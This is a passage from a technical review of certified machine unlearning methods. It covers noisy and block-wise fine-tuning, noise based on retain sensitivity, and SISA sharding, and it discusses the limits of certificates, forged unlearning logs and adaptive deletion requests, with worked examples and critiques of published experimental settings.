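Any two models are at most 2C₂ apart after the clip, whatever the gradients were. Each step then multiplies δ by a factor

θ = Q(ε/r − r/2) − e^ε Q(ε/r + r/2), with r = 2C₂/σ,

where Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. Theorem 4.2 gives the required number of steps as ln(1/δ)/ln(1/θ), or fewer if the developer also adds noise to the starting model.

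If σ equals C₂ and ε is 1, θ is about 0.51. Each step roughly halves δ, and 18 steps bring it below 0.00001. With half as much noise, θ rises to 0.93 and the same guarantee takes about 150 steps.

For C₂ = 20, this means 18 steps with noise of standard deviation 20, compared with 200 steps with noise of standard deviation 29 for gradient clipping. But in a network with 20,000 weights, a noise vector with a standard deviation of 20 has a length of about 2,800. The next clip scales the whole weight vector back to a length of 20, which shrinks what is left of the original weights by a factor of about 140.

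### What is left of the original model?

Koloskova and colleagues plot one CIFAR-10 run that uses the limits from the worked example (C₀ = 20 and C₁ = 10), a learning rate of 0.01, a weight decay of 50 and noise of 0.25. Accuracy falls to almost zero during the noisy steps, but ordinary fine-tuning then overtakes retraining within about one epoch. They conclude that the noisy steps did not erase everything and that the network quickly recovered useful information from its earlier training.

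The settings make this explanation doubtful. With γλ = 0.5, every noisy step halves the weights. According to the caption, the run has 30 such steps, which would divide the original weights by about a billion and leave a vector of length 0.00000002. The appendix lists the same settings with only 11 steps, which would divide the weights by about 2,000 and leave a length of 0.01. These reductions and lengths are calculated from the published settings, not measured in the paper.

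The original model could also have influenced the gradients, but the clipped gradients contribute a total length of at most 0.2, compared with about 41 for the accumulated noise. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore starts from a network that is almost pure noise, and perhaps that noise is a good starting point for training. The paper doesn't report a control run from random weights of the same size, which would show whether the original model helped.

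The noise listed for the 11-step version is also too small for the guarantee the experiments are meant to satisfy, ε = 1 with δ = 0.00001. Under the formula the paper uses, from its appendix, that noise limits the KL divergence to 1 nat, which corresponds to an ε of about 7 or 8. An ε of 1 would take roughly six times as much noise. The less precise formula in Theorem 4.1 would require noise of about 4 for the plotted settings, but strictly it doesn't apply, because γλ is exactly ½.

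The other gradient-clipping settings in the appendix follow the same pattern. When the stated ε changes by a factor of 10, the listed noise changes by a factor of only about 3.2, as it would if the stated ε were really a limit on the KL divergence in nats.

The difference matters because ε is an exponent. Apart from the allowance δ, an outcome can be at most about 2.7 times as likely after unlearning as under the reference when ε = 1, and about 1,100 times as likely when ε = 7. The noise for the output-perturbation baseline does match ε = 1, so the comparison between the two methods unfairly favours noisy fine-tuning.

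### Results on small networks

The main experiments use very small networks, with about 4,000 weights for handwritten digits (MNIST) and 20,000 for CIFAR-10. The forget set is a random tenth of the training data. The noisy phase takes fewer than 100 steps, so almost all of the computation goes into the ordinary fine-tuning that follows. The table shows how many epochs each method needed to reach a given accuracy on CIFAR-10.

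| Target accuracy | Retraining | Output perturbation | Gradient clipping | Model clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 35% | 11 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 45% | 23 | 17 | 16 | 17 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 | 24 |

Noisy fine-tuning does save computation, but its accuracy is low. The ResNet-18 networks that Ding and colleagues retrained reached about 94 percent on the same dataset. Noisy fine-tuning's advantage over retraining also shrinks as the training budget grows, and Koloskova and colleagues accept that retraining may still be the best option for a developer with enough computing power.

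They also tested a ResNet-18 trained on public images. They replaced its last layer with a small three-layer network, froze the other layers, and trained and unlearned only the new ones. The certificate covers the whole model because the frozen layers were never trained on private data. The third Eternal Sunshine paper divides public and private data in the same way, but here the trainable part doesn't have to be linear.

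On CIFAR-10, noisy fine-tuning reached 85 percent accuracy in 9 epochs, about 10 percent faster than retraining. On CIFAR-100, it reached 60 percent in 32 epochs, compared with 34 for retraining. When most of what the network has learned comes from public data, retraining the rest is already quick, so noisy fine-tuning can save little time.

A third method in this test, differentially private training, protects every example from the start and needs no extra noise after a deletion request. However, to protect a group of examples together, its noise must grow at least in proportion to the group's size. On CIFAR-100, the method's accuracy never exceeded 20 percent, even with ε = 50 and a forget set of only 0.5 percent of the data.

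### Accuracy collapse in larger networks

*Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) tested noisy fine-tuning on ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer with several million weights. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88 percent to below 20 percent during the noisy steps and still had not recovered after 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning.

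They then calculated the least noise that gradient clipping can use under the existing proof, however many steps the developer takes. When λC₀ is smaller than C₁, the minimum is

σ² ≥ γ(2 − γλ) · (2q/ε_q) · (2 − λC₀/C₁) · C₀C₁.

When λC₀ is larger than or equal to C₁, it is

σ² > γ(2 − γλ) · (2q/ε_q) · C₁²/λ.

Here q is the order of the Rényi divergence and ε_q is the limit on it, with ε = ε_q + ln(1/δ)/(q − 1). The developer can choose q to minimise q/ε_q, which gives a value of about 48 for ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001.

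In the earlier example without weight decay, the minimum is about 28, so the 29 from Theorem 4.1 was close to the best this proof allows. For the plotted CIFAR-10 run, the minimum at ε = 1 is 1.7, almost seven times the noise used.

The minimum noise level applies to each weight separately, so the total damage grows with the size of the network. A noise vector in d dimensions has a length of about σ√d, while the clipped gradient has a length of at most C₁ however many weights there are. With the same σ, the noise vector for a network with five million weights is about 16 times as long as the one for a network with 20,000.

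Dolgova and Stich stress that this is a limitation of the proof, not of unlearning in general. A better analysis or a different algorithm might give the same certificate with less noise.

### Adding noise to one block at a time

Their own method, block-wise noisy fine-tuning, keeps σ the same but divides the weight space into k orthogonal blocks and applies the noisy steps to one block at a time, holding the others fixed. It then fine-tunes the entire network in the ordinary way. The blocks can be groups of layers, random groups of weights or, as in the main experiments, random directions within each layer.

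The divergences of the blocks add up, so with k equal blocks, each can use only 1/k of the permitted total. This alone would require more noise, but the gradient and the distance between the two models are both smaller within one block, by a factor of about √k. These effects cancel, so every block can use the same σ as before. With four blocks, the noise vector in any one step is half as long.

Every weight has still received noise by the end. The advantage is presumably that most of the network is intact at any moment, so the gradients are still useful and each block can adjust to the damage in the blocks before it.

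The table shows the accuracy of ViT-Tiny on CIFAR-10.

| ε | Blocks | Lowest accuracy in the noisy phase | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | 21.8% | 88.5% |
| 30 | 4 | 20.6% | 89.3% |
| 30 | 32 | 13.5% | 88.7% |
| 50 | 2 | 37.6% | 89.7% |
| 50 | 4 | 41.7% | 89.9% |
| 50 | 32 | 34.4% | 89.6% |

The noise still seriously damages the network, but the network now recovers. The number of blocks makes little difference to the final accuracy, though the noisy phase takes longer with more blocks, about 2 seconds with four and 25 with thirty-two. The total time is 91 to 109 seconds.

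The contrast with the original method was larger in a test on handwritten digits, where a network with 4.4 million weights had to forget the digit 5. With ε = 75, ordinary noisy fine-tuning ended at 14.2 percent test accuracy, while the block-wise version reached 88.1 percent, close to the 89.3 percent of a retrained network. Both misclassified every forgotten image.

But these values of ε are far too large to protect anyone. With ε = 30, an outcome can be ten trillion times as likely after unlearning as under the reference. The block-wise version preserves much more accuracy for the same nominal guarantee, but the tests don't show that it works when ε is small enough for the guarantee to be meaningful.

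The ResNet-18 experiments are an extreme case because their settings list an ε of 165,000, which is too large to guarantee anything. The evidence that the networks forgot comes entirely from their errors and from a membership attack. Averaged over ten runs, each removing a different CIFAR-10 class, the block-wise method reached 83.8 percent test accuracy in 48 seconds, while retraining reached 85.3 percent in 44 minutes. The block-wise networks misclassified every image of the removed class. In the one comparison that included plain fine-tuning, the fine-tuned network still classified more than half of the removed class correctly.

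### Measuring the distance between the models

The block-wise experiments also drop the first clip, which limits the weights to length C₀. This clip ensures that the original and retrained models start at most 2C₀ apart, but the resulting guarantee also covers every other pair of models within that length, including random ones. Dolgova and Stich argue that such a broad guarantee conflicts with making unlearning both accurate and faster than retraining, so they replace 2C₀ with an estimate of the actual distance.

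They call it Δ(ρ), the smallest number for which

Pr[distance between original and retrained model ≤ Δ(ρ)] ≥ 1 − ρ.

The two models in each pair share a random seed, as in the local forgetting bound from the first Eternal Sunshine paper. Like that bound, Δ(ρ) can overstate how much the two distributions of models differ.

To estimate Δ(ρ), the researchers trained ten pairs of networks before any deletion request, replacing some of the training images for one network in each pair. They then chose a cautious value from the ten measured distances. This takes about twenty training runs, which makes sense only if the developer can reuse the estimate for many requests.

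For removing a random tenth of the data, the estimated distance between the two versions of each network was 0.25 for ViT-Tiny, 0.5 for the digit classifier and 50 for ResNet-18. ViT-Tiny started from pre-trained weights, so its two versions had less chance to drift apart. The ResNet-18 versions were 200 times as far apart as the ViT-Tiny ones, which probably explains their very large ε.

A certificate based on Δ(ρ) holds only if the estimate is right, and ten pairs can't rule out an occasional large distance. If one pair in ten ended further apart than the estimate, a sample of ten would include no such pair about a third of the time, far more often than a guarantee with δ = 0.00001 is meant to fail. Dolgova and Stich therefore present their guarantee as conditional on the chosen value, and they recommend re-estimating it whenever the type of deletion changes substantially.

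If the true distance turns out to be larger than the developer estimated, the run still has a certificate, but with a higher ε. The developer can calculate this ε afterwards without repeating the unlearning. Overestimating the distance adds unnecessary noise, but in tests on ViT-Tiny, overestimates of up to about 30 percent had little effect on the final accuracy.

The measurements also suggest a way to reduce the noise. Training often includes a period when accuracy is already high but the two networks in a pair are still close together. A developer who saved a checkpoint from that period could start unlearning there and get a smaller ε with the same noise. *Rewind-to-Delete* uses an earlier checkpoint for much the same reason.

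### Noise that depends on the remaining data

Heinzler and colleagues' argument for reducing the noise in Descent-to-Delete also applies more generally. Differential privacy has to hide every record, so it sets the noise by global sensitivity, the most a result could change between any two datasets that differ in a few records. In unlearning, the amount of noise can depend on the remaining data R without revealing anything about what was removed.

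They define retain sensitivity as the largest change that adding up to m further records could make while R stays fixed:

RS(R) = max over sets Z of at most m records of ‖f(R ∪ Z) − f(R)‖.

The function f is whatever the developer calculates before adding noise, such as the weights after a Newton step. For ε below 1, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of

σ = RS(R) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

is enough for (ε, δ)-unlearning.

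The median shows how large the reduction in noise can be. Suppose every value must lie between 0 and 100, and the remaining data is the nine whole numbers from 1 to 9, with a median of 5. Adding one number can move the median by at most 0.5. In a different dataset, with five 0s and four 100s, adding one number could move it from 0 to 50. Global sensitivity has to account for that dataset even though the developer doesn't have it, so using it requires 100 times as much noise.

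The noise can't be tailored to the forget set in the same way. Heinzler and colleagues explain that a model retrained on R alone has no access to the removed records, so nobody could give it matching noise. Retain sensitivity avoids this problem by considering every forget set that could have been combined with R. Δ(ρ) is less strict because it covers only the kinds of deletion the researchers simulated to estimate it.

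With a Newton-step method on a strongly convex loss, the noise falls to an eighth if the loss on R curves twice as much as in the worst case. In tests on handwritten digits, using logistic regression with a weak penalty on large weights, the model's accuracy was close to that of retraining when the noise was based on retain sensitivity, and close to guessing when it was based on global sensitivity.

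Heinzler and colleagues did not test any neural networks. A developer would also need a way to calculate the retain sensitivity with less computation than retraining, and the paper leaves that problem open. This noise is not guaranteed to protect the people whose data remains in the training set, because its size may reveal something about R.

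## What separates such a guarantee from exact retraining?

Retraining on the remaining data produces the right distribution by construction, so ε and δ are both zero, while a certificate allows a difference bounded by ε and δ. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an attacker receives an unlearned model or one from the reference procedure. If δ is negligible, no outcome is more than e^ε times as likely in one case as in the other, so the attacker can correctly guess which model it received at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) of the time.

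| ε | Highest possible success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 (exact retraining) | 50% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 73.1% |
| 3 | 95.3% |
| 7 | 99.9% |

With ε = 1, the attacker may beat chance by up to 23 percentage points. An attacker who starts with a suspicion of 1 percent can raise it to at most 2.7 percent.

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) argue in *Machine Unlearning* that forgetting an example requires its contribution to the model to be zero, while differential privacy only keeps each example's contribution small.

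### Which model is the reference?

Koloskova and colleagues let the reference be any procedure that never sees the forget set. If the reference is ordinary training on the remaining data, a small ε means the unlearned model is nearly as good as a retrained one. But both their certificate and the Eternal Sunshine bound use a noisy version of the retrained model as the reference.

This difference doesn't affect privacy, because neither reference contains anything about the forget set beyond what the remaining data reveals. But it matters a great deal for usefulness, because a procedure that ruins every model it receives easily satisfies the guarantee. Dolgova and Stich state in their paper on block-wise noisy fine-tuning that the guarantee does not certify high accuracy.

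A noisy reference can also certify a model that has barely changed. Regehr and colleagues construct an algorithm that does this. In the earlier example with ten numbers, training on all of them gives a weight of 3, and retraining without the 12 gives 2. Suppose the developer knows that no deletion can move the weight by more than 1, and chooses ε = 2. The algorithm then works like this:

- If the 12 was never in the data, it publishes a random number between 0.73 and 3.27, a wide range centred on 2.
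- If the 12 was in the data and has to go, it draws from that same wide range 13.5 percent of the time. Otherwise it draws from the narrow range between 2.73 and 3.27, centred on the original weight.

No outcome is more than e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely in one case as in the other, so the certificate is valid with δ = 0. Yet "unlearning" returns a number close to the original 3 at least 86 percent of the time. This satisfies the certificate because the reference is so noisy that it sometimes returns such numbers too.

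Regehr and colleagues consider such behaviour contrary to the spirit of unlearning. They propose also judging a method by the accuracy of its reference run, which rules out this version. The trick also works only when ε is large relative to the number of weights. With 1,000 weights and ε = 1, for example, the algorithm almost always draws from the wide range around the retrained model.

The guarantee can also be defined without a reference. In *When to Forget?*, Van Waerebeke, Lorenzi and colleagues (2025) require that the output be nearly the same whichever forget set the developer removed, as long as the remaining data is the same. They prove that this implies the usual guarantee with the same ε and δ, and that the usual guarantee implies theirs with ε doubled. Under a usual certificate with ε = 1, an attacker choosing between two candidate forget sets can therefore be right up to 88 percent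 of the time. Their definition doesn't exclude useless models either.

### A certificate that covers every starting point

The original guarantee for noisy fine-tuning also covers random starting weights. Dolgova and Stich argue against such a broad guarantee by comparing a random start with a trained one.

Their Proposition 3.2 concerns the chance of ending below some target accuracy:

Pr[failure from a random start] ≤ e^ε × Pr[failure from the trained start] + 2δ.

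Suppose that unlearning takes a tenth as many steps as retraining and misses the target in only 1 percent of runs. With ε = 1, the same procedure started from random weights misses it in at most 2.7 percent of runs. But training from random weights on the remaining data is retraining, so the developer could retrain in a tenth of the steps, which contradicts the initial assumption.

The argument assumes that the certificate covers random starting weights, that the number of steps does not depend on the weights, and that retraining with a 2.7 percent failure rate takes about as long as retraining with a 1 percent failure rate. Dolgova and Stich concede that the last assumption may not always hold, and describe their result as a structural tension rather than a strict impossibility.

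The guarantee is also meaningful only when ε is small and the procedure is reliable. With ε = 7, a 1 percent failure rate starting from the trained model places no limit on the failure rate starting from a random initialization.

The proposition casts some doubt on the savings that Koloskova and colleagues report. On CIFAR-10, their gradient-clipping method reached 50 percent accuracy in 23 epochs, compared with 30 for retraining. If the method did so reliably and the certificate held at ε = 1, the same procedure would reach 50 percent in 23 epochs from random weights. The saving would then come from the procedure, so a developer with no original model could get it too. However, the noise they list corresponds to an ε of about 7 or 8, and at that level the proposition doesn't settle whether the saving depends on the original model.

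A weaker guarantee avoids the contradiction. If the noise is based on Δ(ρ), the estimated distance between the original and the retrained model, the guarantee no longer covers a random starting point. Descent-to-Delete never had this problem because its noise already depends on a similar limit on distance.

For strongly convex losses, theory can give a bound on the distance without any trial runs. If two training runs share a random seed, a step on identical batches shrinks the distance between them, and a step on differing batches adds at most 2ηL, where η is the learning rate and L is the maximum gradient norm. The bound is most useful for small forget sets. When the forget set is a random tenth of the data and batches hold 64 examples, more than 99 percent of batches contain a forgotten example, so the bound grows at almost every step. Dolgova and Stich cite similar results for some shallow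 networks, but no general formula exists for deep ones.

### When can unlearning cost less than retraining?

Van Waerebeke and colleagues give the most complete answer, though only for strongly convex losses. They compare the best possible unlearning method with the best possible retraining method by the number of single-example gradients each needs on its hardest problem. The unlearning method starts from the exact minimum of the full loss and may add noise, but it can't use the forget set.

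The answer depends on how accurate the final model has to be. Let e be the permitted excess loss on the remaining data, and e₀ the most that an untrained model could have. Retraining takes a number of steps proportional to e₀/e. Let r be the share of the data to forget, d the number of weights, and κ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε the strictness of the certificate. For small r, and ignoring constants in the second and third results, they prove the following:

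- **If e is above r(r + √d κ)e₀**, adding noise to the original weights is enough, with no training at all.
- **If e is above r²(1 + dκ²)e₀**, adding noise and then fine-tuning costs less than retraining. The ratio of the two costs is r²(1 + dκ²)e₀/e.
- **If e is below r²(1 + κ²)e₀**, every method in this class needs at least some fixed fraction of the retraining time, however small the forget set is.

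With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, κ is about 4.8. The table applies the three results to a model with 1,000 weights that has to forget 100 of a million examples.

| Permitted excess loss, as a share of e₀ | What the theorems imply |
|---|---|
| Above 1.5% | Add noise and stop |
| 0.024% to 1.5% | Noise and fine-tuning beat retraining |
| 0.000024% to 0.024% | Unknown |
| Below 0.000024% | No large saving is possible |

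The unknown range exists because the second threshold grows with the number of weights but the third doesn't. Van Waerebeke and colleagues leave that range unresolved.

The size of the forget set matters most, since its share of the data is squared in the bound. A suggested realistic target for e is about e₀/n, where n is the number of examples. For the model above, deleting one example would then take about 2 percent as much computation as retraining, and deleting seven at once would take as much as retraining. If the forget set is a random tenth of the data, as in many experiments, the theorems guarantee no saving at any accuracy.

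The impossibility result relies on pairs of problems that have the same minimum on the full data but different minima on the remaining data. The developer can't tell from the original weights which problem applies, and so has to sample the remaining data. If the target is strict enough, this takes about as many samples as retraining.

They also measured the computation needed for a handwritten-digit classifier to forget 1 percent of its data, and found the predicted regions where unlearning was trivial, efficient or inefficient. But they set the noise using the true distance between the two minima, which a developer would have to retrain to find.

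The ban on using the forget set turns out to be costly. A follow-up by Van Waerebeke, Lorenzi and colleagues (2026), *Variance-Reduced (ε, δ)-Unlearning using Forget Set Gradients*, lifts it. At each step, the method draws one remaining example and one forgotten example and moves along

∇ℓ(w, remaining) − ∇ℓ(w₀, remaining) − [r/(1 − r)] ∇ℓ(w₀, forgotten),

where ℓ is the loss on one example and w₀ the original weights. The last two terms average to zero, because the gradients of all the data cancel at the original minimum. They therefore don't change the average direction, but they remove much of the randomness that comes from looking at one example at a time.

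In the example with ten numbers, the gradient on a single remaining number x is w − x, so a descent step moves w towards x, which may be far from the retrained weight of 2. The first two terms of the new formula give (w − x) − (3 − x) = w − 3, whatever x is. The last term is −(1/9)(3 − 12) = 1. The sum is w − 2, so a descent step moves w towards the retrained weight.

The method adds noise at the end to obtain its certificate. The paper proves that, for strict enough targets, the method eventually outperforms every gradient method that ignores the forget set, including fine-tuning on the remaining data.

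There is no comparable theory for neural networks. *Langevin Unlearning* explains that its convergence rate for non-convex losses depends on constants that are hard to estimate, so it cannot directly state how much computation the method saves over retraining.

### Retraining only part of the model

A developer who plans ahead can have exact unlearning for less than the price of full retraining. Bourtoule and colleagues call their method SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training:

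1. Divide the training data at random into shards, so that each example is in exactly one.
2. Train a separate model on each shard.
3. Within a shard, add the data one slice at a time and save the weights before each new slice.
4. To make a prediction, combine the models' answers, for example by majority vote.
5. To delete an example, go back to the weights saved before its slice and retrain that one model from there without the example.

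The other models were never trained on the deleted example, so they can stay as they are. The result has the same distribution as sharded training on the remaining data. Sharded training is again a particular choice of reference, and a collection of small models may be less accurate than one model trained on all the data.

The experiments with 20 shards of 50 slices show both the savings and the loss of accuracy.

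| Dataset | Deletions | Speed-up over retraining | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping records) | 8 | 4.63 times | under 2 points |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 18 | 2.45 times | under 2 points |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 points |

The ImageNet figure is for top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses. Each shard has too little data for such a hard task. Starting every model from pre-trained weights reduced the drop in accuracy to about 2 points.

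The speed-up shrinks because deletions soon reach most of the shards. If 39 deletions fall at random on 20 shards, about 86 percent of the shards contain at least one. Bourtoule and colleagues find that sharding saves time only while the number of deletions is below three times the number of shards. Slicing always helps, but it requires storing up to 1,000 sets of weights in this case. A developer who has already trained a single model on all the data cannot use SISA without starting again.

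### Can anyone check that unlearning happened?

Bourtoule and colleagues assume an honest provider who also has to convince the user that the data is gone. The weights alone can't show this because, as they point out, the same training data can produce different weights and different data can produce the same weights.

Thudi and colleagues (2021), whom Koloskova and colleagues cite on servers that might forge unlearning, use this to argue that final weights alone can't prove anything about deletion. In the example of the ten numbers, suppose the nine that remain are 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4. A dishonest developer keeps the original weight of 3, claims to have retrained without the 12, and presents a training log as evidence. Every batch in the log is either 3 and 3 or 2 and 4. The log contains no 12, and because every batch averages 3, training on these batches does lead to a weight of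 3.

A user could object that the log is implausible. Only one in twelve random pairs from those nine numbers averages 3, so the chance of ten such batches in a row is about 1 in 62 billion. The forgery would fail if the developer had to use a random seed that someone else chose. But the evidence would then come from the seed and the log instead of the weights, which supports the original argument.

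Certificates have the same limitation, since ε and δ describe a procedure and not any single model it produces. An auditor who can run the procedure many times may be able to disprove a certificate. With ε = 1, for example, an attack that reliably tells unlearned models from reference models more than 73 percent of the time would disprove it. Failing to find such an attack does not prove that the certificate holds.

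### When outsiders see more than one model

Even exact retraining does not protect the deleted data from someone who also saw the old model. Suppose a model's only weight is the average of its training numbers. If the developer publishes a weight of 3 for ten numbers and then 2 for the remaining nine, anyone can work out that the deleted number was 10 × 3 − 9 × 2 = 12.

*When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) tests a membership attack that compares a model before and after unlearning by full retraining. The attack did less well against SISA with five shards because, according to the paper, combining several models dilutes the influence of each example. A noisy method can protect people from this attack better than exact retraining does. Heinzler and colleagues note that a model trained with differential privacy from the start avoids the comparison, because a deletion requires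 no second model.

Another problem arises when people decide what to delete after seeing a published model. Koloskova and colleagues' guarantee covers a series of deletion requests only if the requests do not depend on earlier outputs. According to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, SISA's exactness depends on the same condition.

Suppose a developer assigns 40 people to two shards by coin flips, 20 land in each, and the published predictions reveal who is in which shard. Someone then gets everyone in one shard to request deletion. The developer follows the SISA procedure correctly, which leaves all 20 remaining people in the other shard. Retraining from scratch on those 20 people would put them all in that shard only about once in a million runs, so the result does not have the same distribution as retraining. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* instead draws each shard independently and proves a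 guarantee for deletion requests that react to published models.

Even full retraining with fresh randomness can leak information about deleted data if people decide whether to withdraw based on the published model. Suppose one contributor to the ten numbers will withdraw if the published weight is above 2.5. The weight is 3 because of the 12, so that person withdraws, and later the owner of the 12 does too. The developer then retrains perfectly on the other eight numbers. Anyone who knows the first person's rule and can tell from the new model that this person is gone learns that the old weight was above 2.5, which is a clue about the 12.

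*Forget Unlearning*, by Chourasia and Shah, adopts a stronger definition that allows for such requests. Van Waerebeke and colleagues note that meeting it required applying differential privacy to the whole training set. This protection can increase error. In the error rates Regehr and colleagues compare for strongly convex losses, the part due to deletions is d²/ε² times as large with differential privacy as with retraining, ignoring constants. For a model with d = 1,000 weights and ε = 1, that is a factor of a million.
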